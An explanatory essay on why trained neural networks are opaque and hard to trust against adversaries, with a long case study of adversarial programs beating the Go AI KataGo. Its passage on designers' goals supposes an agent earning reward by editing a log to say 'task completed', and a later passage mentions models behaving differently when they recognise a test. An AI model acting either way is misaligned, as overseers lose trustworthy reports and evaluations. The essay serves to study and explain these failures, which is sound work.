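# Opacity of deep-learning systems and the limits of trusting them in adversarial, high-stakes decisions

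## Why a trained network's reasons cannot be read off it

In deep learning, a computer makes a program by fitting it to examples, instead of a person writing its rules. The result is a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths come from training on those examples. Neural networks pick out vehicles in drone footage, fly aircraft in trials, draft advice and find flaws in other software, often very well. But large networks are called opaque because, although people can see every number inside them, nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers why a network gave a particular output.

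Opacity hardly matters in a film recommender. It matters much more where mistakes can kill and an adversary, someone who chooses inputs or situations to make a system fail, is looking for them. These conditions are normal in war and cyber security, and often present in a crisis between armed states. Good evidence that a system will withstand accidents can be nearly worthless as evidence that it will withstand an adversary, partly for mathematical reasons.

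### How training sets the numbers

A single unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), and adds the results together with a constant. Under one common rule, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3 and a constant of −0.5. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the total falls to −0.7 and the unit outputs 0. The value a unit outputs for a particular input is its activation. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

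A network stacks such units in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, each later layer takes in the activations of the one before, and the last layer gives the output, such as scores for "tank" and "lorry". A language model takes in text converted to numbers and outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The largest models have trillions of parameters.

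Training starts with parameters chosen at random, so at first the output is nonsense. The training program shows the network an example and measures the error. Suppose the picture shows a tank and the network gives "tank" a score of 0.3 where 1 would be right; the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. For each parameter, calculus then gives a slope, meaning how fast the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program moves the parameter the other way:

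new value = old value − step size × slope

With a slope of −0.4 and a step size of 0.01, the parameter rises by 0.004. The program updates all the parameters this way at once, moves on to the next batch of examples, and repeats until the error stops falling. The training objective is the score that this process pushes the network to improve.

People design a neural network's training procedure and choose its examples, but they specify only how it learns, not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on network internals. An older air-defence program might contain a line that raises the alarm when an aircraft flies above a certain speed with its transponder off. An officer can read that line, think of an airliner with a broken transponder, and object. A neural network that does the same job contains no such line,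 only a great many numbers. Each number has its value because, in combination with all the others, that value kept the error low on average over the training examples.

A trained network's reasons are hard to identify even with full access to it. Whoever holds the network can record every activation, switch off any unit and rerun the same input as often as they like. Neuroscientists don't have this much access to a brain.

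### Secrecy, expertise and size

People may call a system a black box for quite different reasons. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, repeat Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect it because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that the model is not especially complex. A judge could order the owner to disclose how it works, and a ministry that lacks expertise can hire an expert. Neither remedy works for scale and complexity, which leave the owner's best engineers in much the same position as everyone else.

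An officer who uses a contractor's classified system probably faces all three sources of opacity at once, and it is easy to propose a fix for the wrong one. For example, publishing a large network's parameters would end the secrecy but would not make the network any less complex.

A network can also be opaque in two ways. Søgaard, whose terms Doboszewski and Elder also report, uses "inference-opacity" for the inability to explain why a network gave a particular output for a particular input, and "training-opacity" for the inability to explain why training on particular data produced its parameters. After an accident, investigators would want both explanations. If a network mistook a bus for a tank because of a shadow, knowing this would explain the error, but investigators would also want to know which training images made the network rely on shadows, so that they could identify other errors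 it might make.

The philosopher Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) classifies opacity by who knows, or could find out, how a system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" when the person affected doesn't know but the institution running the system could find out, as when a bank refuses a credit card and tells the customer only that the system has decided. Müller lists "target identified and engaged" among the outputs that might reach a person this way. Opacity is "standard" when the experts don't know either, which is the ordinary case with machine learning, and "deep" when the experts cannot possibly know.

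Müller's argument for the last of these is about data and privacy. An analyst can say what a given method reveals about a supposedly anonymous dataset, but not what some future method might reveal, or what might come out if somebody combines the data with another dataset. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the inside of a trained network must stay unreadable. A network with fixed parameters is a finite calculation, all of it open to inspection, and better tools may make more of it understandable. For a weapon, the closest parallel is perhaps its future inputs, since no analyst can list today every situation it will meet.

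Doboszewski and Elder argue that opacity does not by itself rule out trust. Their example is a hard case, because astronomers who image black holes work from sparse, noisy radio data that many different pictures would fit, and they can't go and look. Even so, they argue, astronomers could establish the reliability of an opaque learned method, provided that other methods give independent checks on its results. Philosophers long ago made a similar point about microscopes, that people can have good grounds to trust an instrument without understanding how it works. On this view, trust depends on a record of right answers under known conditions, together with some other way of telling when an answer is wrong.

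This argument for relying on independent checks deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of military AI, where people often treat "we can't explain it" as settling the matter. But it is limited in war because an enemy, unlike a black hole observed by a telescope, can deliberately alter the signals being measured. The checks must also withstand an enemy who is trying to defeat them and may be able to fool the radar and the camera at the same time.

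### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the technical reason to doubt that each unit in a network stands for one recognisable thing. If each unit did, reading the network would be laborious but straightforward.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this picture contains a wheel". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, defines superposition as a layer with *n* units representing many more than *n* features, each as a direction in the space of activations.

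Take a layer with two units. Its state at any moment is a point on a flat sheet, with one unit's activation as the horizontal coordinate and the other's as the vertical. Now store three features, A, B and C, as three arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers measure how strongly a feature is on by multiplying the state by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees. So when only A is on, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, although neither is present.

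| Features switched on | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false readings in the top row do no harm because the next layer can treat negative values as zero, leaving only A. With two features on, each reads at half strength. With all three on, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together, as is the case for most things in the world. For example, few sentences are about both Portuguese grammar and diesel engines.

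A person who inspects one unit at a time will see the horizontal unit respond to A, B and C. The unit has no single meaning, because the meanings belong to directions that run across both units. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks and found the triangle above, in which each of the three features takes up two-thirds of a dimension. They also found pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with each feature taking up half a dimension. The networks learned these arrangements without being told to use them. A layer with thousands of units has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the false readings can be much smaller than 0.5.

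Superposition in large language models is less certain than many summaries suggest. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave good reason to think that it happens in some networks, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not claim that the paper showed more than that. Barez and colleagues still list superposition in language models as a hypothesis. They point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things even in a network with enough units to represent each one separately, so a polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition.

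### The 2026 dispute over single units

For some years, most researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret single units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example, a unit in an image network that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the unit was the wrong thing to study. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, which they hoped would be easier to interpret.

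In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who had helped to establish the old view, argues that it was mostly a mistake and that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. Cammarata attributes the trouble in the image network behind the cat-and-car unit largely to a poor architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The figures for language models come from preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, which counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had put the interpretable share at about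 1.7% by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the apparent muddle to the way units learn, with new responses developing from earlier ones. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The resulting mixture looks arbitrary unless you know how it developed during training.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that individual neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features found by sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, later examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and the fourth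 Gospel, because in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both camps could be partly right. The layers of a language model pass on their results by adding them to a shared list of numbers. Linsefors expects compression like superposition in that list, where space is short, but not in the units, where the false readings would cause too much noise.

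So the parts may be more legible than almost anyone thought in 2023, but one difficulty in working out a network's reasons from them is how many there are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of units. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that only a small share of the units matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the exercise on 23 open models of different sizes, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of units a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number it needs per token rises, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to about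 286,000 in the largest.

A commander or an investigator needs an explanation of why the system gave an output, and must be able to test it by checking whether it predicts what would change that output. A list of 286,000 correctly labelled active units for each token of an answer several hundred tokens long is scientifically remarkable, but it isn't such an explanation. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for tracing a network's internal steps explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

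The other difficulty is the choice of inputs used to test an explanation. Tigges and colleagues had a research agent write descriptions of units, and a judge given a unit's description could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), asks how well such descriptions hold up on gibberish, on patterns new to the model, and on prompts written to break it. This matters here because an adversary would pick those inputs. The units that remain unexplained matter for the same reason. Leaving 3% unexplained is a fine result in biology, but in a network with a million units that is 30,000, and some dangerous behaviour might depend on very few of them.

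The work still has some use for safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected units detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Cammarata is probably right that the outlook has improved. But as of late 2026, nobody can use legible units to explain reliably why a large model did what it did.

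### What designers want and what the network learns

Even if we could read every unit perfectly, we would still have to work out what the units do together. It helps to distinguish between what the designers want, the training objective, and the learned objective, which is whatever the trained system in fact pursues or treats as success.

A network might be trained to find ambulances in aerial photographs so that nobody attacks them. The designers want no ambulance to come to harm. A training program can't compute that, so they use a training objective it can compute, which is agreement with the labels on 50,000 photographs, 2,000 of which show an ambulance. This objective differs from the designers' goal because it counts a misclassified ambulance and a misclassified tractor as one error each. A network could therefore score 99.9% even if all 50 of its errors were misclassified ambulances.

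Suppose that all the ambulances in the photographs have white roofs and nothing else does. A network that has learned "ambulance" and a network that has learned "white roof" give the same answers on all 50,000 photographs, so the training objective scores them equally. Which one training produces depends on incidental matters, such as which pattern is easier to learn. Testing on more photographs from the same collection can't tell them apart either. Their answers differ when mud covers an ambulance's roof, or when the enemy works out the rule and paints the roofs of its missile launchers white.

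The designers should add photographs of muddy ambulances to the collection, but this eliminates only one wrong rule. Other wrong rules still fit the photographs, and nobody has thought of most of them.

The same problem can arise in systems that act. Suppose an AI agent earns its training score whenever a log shows the entry "task completed". As long as the entry appears only when the task is done, an agent that pursues the task and an agent that pursues the entry behave identically. If both are then allowed to edit the log, their behaviour will differ, because the second can add the entry without doing the task. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts, and that tests of behaviour alone can't tell them apart until something fails in use.

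### An adversary is not bad luck

Engineers deal with bad luck by testing the system in rain, dust and vibration, adding a safety margin, and accepting a small rate of failure. These measures do little against a person who wants the system to fail, as a short calculation shows.

Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds everything up:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

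Let a score above zero mean "hostile". The input is a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which makes 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. An adversary may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05, a twentieth of the full range, which a person looking at the picture might well not notice. The best plan is to raise every pixel whose weight is positive and lower every pixel whose weight is negative, each by the full 0.05. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

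ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the sum in brackets is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and the shift is 0.05 × 100 = 5. A picture that scored −3, safely on the harmless side, now scores +2.

Random changes of the same size have a much smaller effect. Suppose the weather changes each pixel by 0.05, independently and with equal chances of up or down, and every weight is exactly 0.01 in size. Most of the changes now cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is 0.05 × √(10,000 × 0.01²), which is 0.05. The adversary's changes shift the score by a hundred times that amount. Random noise would have to land 60 standard deviations out to raise the score from −3 to zero, which doesn't happen. The ratio of a hundred is the square root of the number of inputs, so the problem gets worse with higher-resolution cameras. For a picture of a million pixels, the ratio is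 a thousand.

An engineer could therefore test this classifier on noisy pictures for years without seeing a failure, and still learn almost nothing about how it would perform against an adversary.

For small changes to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, with slopes in place of the weights. An adversary who has a copy of the network can compute those slopes with the same calculus that training uses, but holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input. Without a copy, the adversary can often submit many inputs and observe the outputs, or practise on a similar network. Inputs chosen to cause an error are called adversarial inputs, and often they wouldn't mislead a person.

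The calculation overstates the adversary's power by assuming control of every pixel in an enemy's camera. On a battlefield, adversaries have to work with paint, decoys, netting and their own movements, and dust and viewing angle will spoil some of their efforts. People have to find out case by case how much these limits protect a given system. The principle also applies wherever an opponent controls part of a system's input, including the moves in a game and the manoeuvres in a dogfight.

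### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has passed every test so far. There is an exact answer to how much that shows, and it has conditions attached.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails on a case. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

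(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After 30 live firings without a failure, which is a lot for an expensive weapon, the upper bound is about 10%. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

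Those figures are demanding but sound, and they are enough for many purposes. They hold only if later cases come from the same source as the tests, in the same proportions. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the cases in the test programme, and never fails on anything else. It will get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, and the engineers will then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. But if an opponent finds that kind of input and presents nothing else, the failure rate will be 100%. The reported bound does not cover this case, because it applies only to the average failure rate over the mix of inputs used in testing.

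Machines that run the same network also don't fail independently. If a thousand drones carry the same network, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, so an opponent only has to discover it once. Human sentries also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same time.

Even without an adversary, test cases may not match later ones for reasons inside the model or its training, and Barez and colleagues list several. If the training data contains copies of the test questions, the score measures memory, and they cite work in which a single copy was enough to inflate it. A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it classifies its situation as a test, rightly or wrongly, and may then behave differently from how it would in use. Tests of behaviour can also confirm only that a capability is present, never that it is absent.

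Any serious test programme hires its own attackers, which is much better than testing with noise. But when those attackers give up after a month, the result depends partly on their own abilities as well as on the system, and there is no equivalent of the 3/n bound for an enemy with more time or a different idea.

People deciding whether to rely on an opaque system still have several kinds of evidence. Trials, with or without a hired opponent, show how the system behaved in the situations the testers thought to set up. Inspecting its internals may reveal an aim or a rule that no trial would have triggered. Explanations, whether from a separate tool or from the system itself in words, are useful if they predict what the system does next. Formal verification can prove that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, which no number of trials can do, but someone has to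 choose the property and the range. Human review, where a person can refuse the output, helps to the extent that the reviewer has the time and information to disagree.

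## KataGo, a superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its creator, David Wu, published it in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts have used it as a playing partner and to analyse their games. In late 2022, researchers announced that a much weaker program could beat it almost every time, and a strong amateur on their team later learned to do the same without a computer's help. Before the announcement, KataGo had trained on about 57 million games against itself and had been in public use for three years, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses behind these losses.

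### The rules that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. An empty point that touches a group in two places counts as one liberty. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even if it is still on the board.

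A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores points for territory, the area their stones surround. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. The rules for computer play omit this step, so a stray enemy stone can stop a whole territory from counting. Another rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position, which stops games from going on forever.

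### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. As Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the network takes in the board, and its main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo trains by playing against itself. Training pushes the estimate towards the results of those games, and the move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest.

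The search grows a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per "visit". At each of its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move with the highest value of

average estimate + α × move probability × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

The average covers every position the search has examined after that move. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves the network rates as likely but the search has hardly tried, and the constant α sets its size. At the opponent's turns, KataGo subtracts a similar bonus from each move's average and follows the move with the lowest result. When the visits run out, it usually plays the move with the most visits. With about 128 visits per move, KataGo is already stronger than the best human players.

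Search corrects the network when the estimates become more accurate a few moves further on. It does much less when the estimates are wrong along the whole line of play. Suppose a group will die eight moves from now, and the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 99% in every position before the capture and 1% in every position after it. If 10 of the 1,000 positions examined after a candidate move lie beyond the capture, the average is

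(990 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.98

and the move still looks excellent. Nothing steers the search towards the fatal line either, because no position on the way looks worse than its neighbours. Even if each player has only three plausible moves per turn, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 lines of eight moves. A bigger search will find the capture in the end, but each extra move before the capture triples the number of lines.

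### A program trained to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a second program to beat it. The attacking program started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search differed from KataGo's only in that, at KataGo's turns, it used the frozen network to predict KataGo's move instead of assuming an opponent like itself. It could query the network on any position but had no access to the parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and deeper searches as the attacking program started to win.

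The attacking program's first successful method was to get KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacking program did too, and the game ended. KataGo scored nothing for areas containing enemy stones and lost. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

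Some people objected that KataGo lost only because of the rules used, since a human referee would have removed the scattered stones as dead and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo was trained and configured to use those rules. Its training covered many rule sets, with the current one supplied as an input, and no rule set was more common in training than the one in these games. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass its turn as a human would.

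The reply is right about what happened, but the passing attack is weak evidence about KataGo as people use it. The attack depends on KataGo playing with little or no search, and it stopped working at 32 visits per move. It was also easy to block. When the researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had useful moves left, the attacking program lost all 1,000 of its games.

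Even this simple patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the best choice is to pass. The patched KataGo had to move instead, and another attacking program learned to win by setting up these standoffs, although it lost to the unpatched version.

### The ring

The researchers then trained a new attacking program against the patched KataGo. This attacker found the cyclic attack, which doesn't involve passing or any dispute about the score and also works on KataGo without the patch.

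The attacking program builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds that group with stones that link up into a ring. The attacking program slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacking program began its small group at move 20 and its encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until about one move before the capture.

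With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacking program. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacking program took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% won 94% of its games against the patched network.

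More search therefore helps KataGo avoid these traps, but not reliably. The team's expert took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The team then trained the adversary further against deeper searches, and its traps became harder to detect. The average distance between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, and by the arithmetic above, such a delay greatly increases the search needed. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits.

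### Beaten by novices

The attacking program is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played over 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about a beginner's level.

The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacking program. No single scale of strength can represent these results. The Elo system, for example, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. KataGo's very high rating accurately summarizes its results against ordinary opponents, but doesn't guarantee any minimum performance against an opponent trained to beat KataGo.

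Go is no exception, even though KataGo trained by playing against copies of itself and an idealised form of self-play provably settles on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A copy of KataGo misjudges the same positions as KataGo does, so self-play gives it no incentive to steer the game towards them.

The attack also works on other programs. The attacking program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that top professionals almost never beat. It had no further training and still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. These win rates are low, but remarkable for a program that loses to novices.

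People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a very strong amateur, studied the game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. The bot belonged to somebody else, and Pelrine had no access to its network. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits per move.

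*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an essay on these results, drew the objection that the credit belongs to the algorithm that found the trick with a great deal of computing. That is a fair point about credit, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on such a program, because the essay explains the method in a few short steps.

### Why a ring might cause the error

In the discussion under the essay, Wu offered an explanation based on how the network passes information across the board. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines the values at a point only with those at the points next to it, and information spreads one step per layer. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone.

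In a simple example, four stones, A, B, C and D, are in a row and each has one liberty of its own. A passes 1 to B. D passes 1 to C, which adds its own liberty and passes 2 to B. B adds its own liberty to the 1 from A and the 2 from C, which gives the correct total of 4. This method works for any group without loops, even if it branches.

A ring of twelve stones might have six liberties in all. A running total that travels round the ring reaches six on the first lap. Nothing marks where the count started, so the same six liberties can be added again on later laps, and the ring seems to have 12 liberties, or 18. A group with that many liberties would be in no danger. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, which is a more complicated calculation.

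Training does little to make the network learn that calculation. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary games, so the simple method almost always gives the right answer. As with the network that learned "white roof" instead of "ambulance", ordinary tests would rarely expose KataGo's error.

The best evidence for Wu's explanation is that KataGo's misjudgement went away when Wu edited a position so that the ring no longer joined up but the inner group was still surrounded. The essay's author had doubted the explanation because KataGo handles other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring.

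Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other while the best move stayed the same. At layer 26, two or three channels (sets of units that do the same calculation at every point of the board) differed sharply between the two positions. The same channels changed most when Wu later trained KataGo on ring positions. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken. The researchers warn that the error may arise in earlier layers and only become visible at layer 26.

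These results connect the error to rings and to a few places in the network, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, and described part of it as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". KataGo's inputs already mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so any double counting must affect larger totals, or the judgement of safety that the network builds on them.

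Other work on the network's internals has not settled the question. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke down KataGo's estimates into the effects of combinations of stones. Fairly few combinations mattered, but most of these involved many stones, which makes them hard for a person to turn into a rule.

### Training on the attack

The obvious remedy is to add the inputs that defeated a system to its training data, which is called adversarial training. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions, many of them chosen by hand. By May 2023, the original attacking program had lost all 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings,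 which it now built at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The other was a vision transformer, a different type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attacking programs against each defence.

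| Network attacked | Attack | Visits per move by the attacked network | Games won by the attack | Attack's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, updated through 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring attack from the same series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
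| Network after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% looks odd because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly, and the figure includes the compute used to train the original attacking program. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

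In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo adds a second stone to one that the attacking program can capture, and so gives away two stones for nothing. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the attacking program's dead groups comes back to life. A human would not offer the gift. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. Deeper search mostly stops the attack, whose success rate falls quickly above about 1,000 visits.

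In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the updated ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and the updated ring attack's from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the attack with the bigger ring, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine copied this attack too and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

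KataGo's developer patched the program against every known attack, and each time the researchers found another. The ring attacks look almost identical to people, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop them all by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than this general defence.

### Nine rounds and a different network

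The nine-round defence was meant to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, the researchers trained the network until it resisted the latest attacking program, then trained the attacking program until it won again or its budget ran out. At 256 visits per move, the network soon won over 95% of games against each attacking program used in its training, and it still beat those from earlier rounds. But it kept losing to attacks it had not been trained against.

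The defence worked better at higher search levels. The new ring attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. However, the final attacking program in the series still won 42% at 65,536. The defence also weakened KataGo's play somewhat. With equal search, the network from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the defended one.

The vision transformer tested Wu's explanation as well as serving as a defence. If the trouble comes from passing totals between neighbouring points, a network that can compare distant points directly might avoid it. The researchers trained one by self-play to about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% to the original attacking program, which had never trained against it. In a small hand-made position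 that Black was winning, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

So convolution cannot be the whole cause, though the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in training, remains possible. The researchers suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They also found that more training made both the transformer and a small convolutional network stronger at ordinary Go but also more vulnerable to the original attack. This is direct evidence against the hope that enough skill eventually removes such weaknesses.

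A network that combined convolutional and transformer layers gave a better result, but on an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reported that this design cut the average success rate of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used ring positions from the existing attack, and KataGo's history shows that resisting a known attack is easier than resisting new ones. The paper left other attacks to future work.

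Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a robust Go program. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a defender who could generate varied attacks with less computing might learn to resist enough of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still studying it. Every network they tested stayed fixed during the attack, as installed programs usually do.

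### Where this stands in 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began to release that month. Nobody seems to have published a test of those networks against a newly trained attacking program, so we don't know whether a ring still beats the current KataGo. KataGo's record up to 2024 suggests that a determined attacker would probably find a weakness.

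Researchers still treat KataGo as an authority on Go. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses its estimates at 2,000 visits as the correct answers for positions from about 10,000 games that stronger players had reviewed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a game. Both uses are reasonable because large rings are rare in ordinary games and nobody chose these positions to fool KataGo. Its estimates would deserve much less trust in a game against someone who had studied the attack.

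## AI fighter pilots and tactics that human pilots avoid

Learned systems have also beaten expert humans in simulated air combat. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range, using only guns. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the winning AI came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. The AI then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none.

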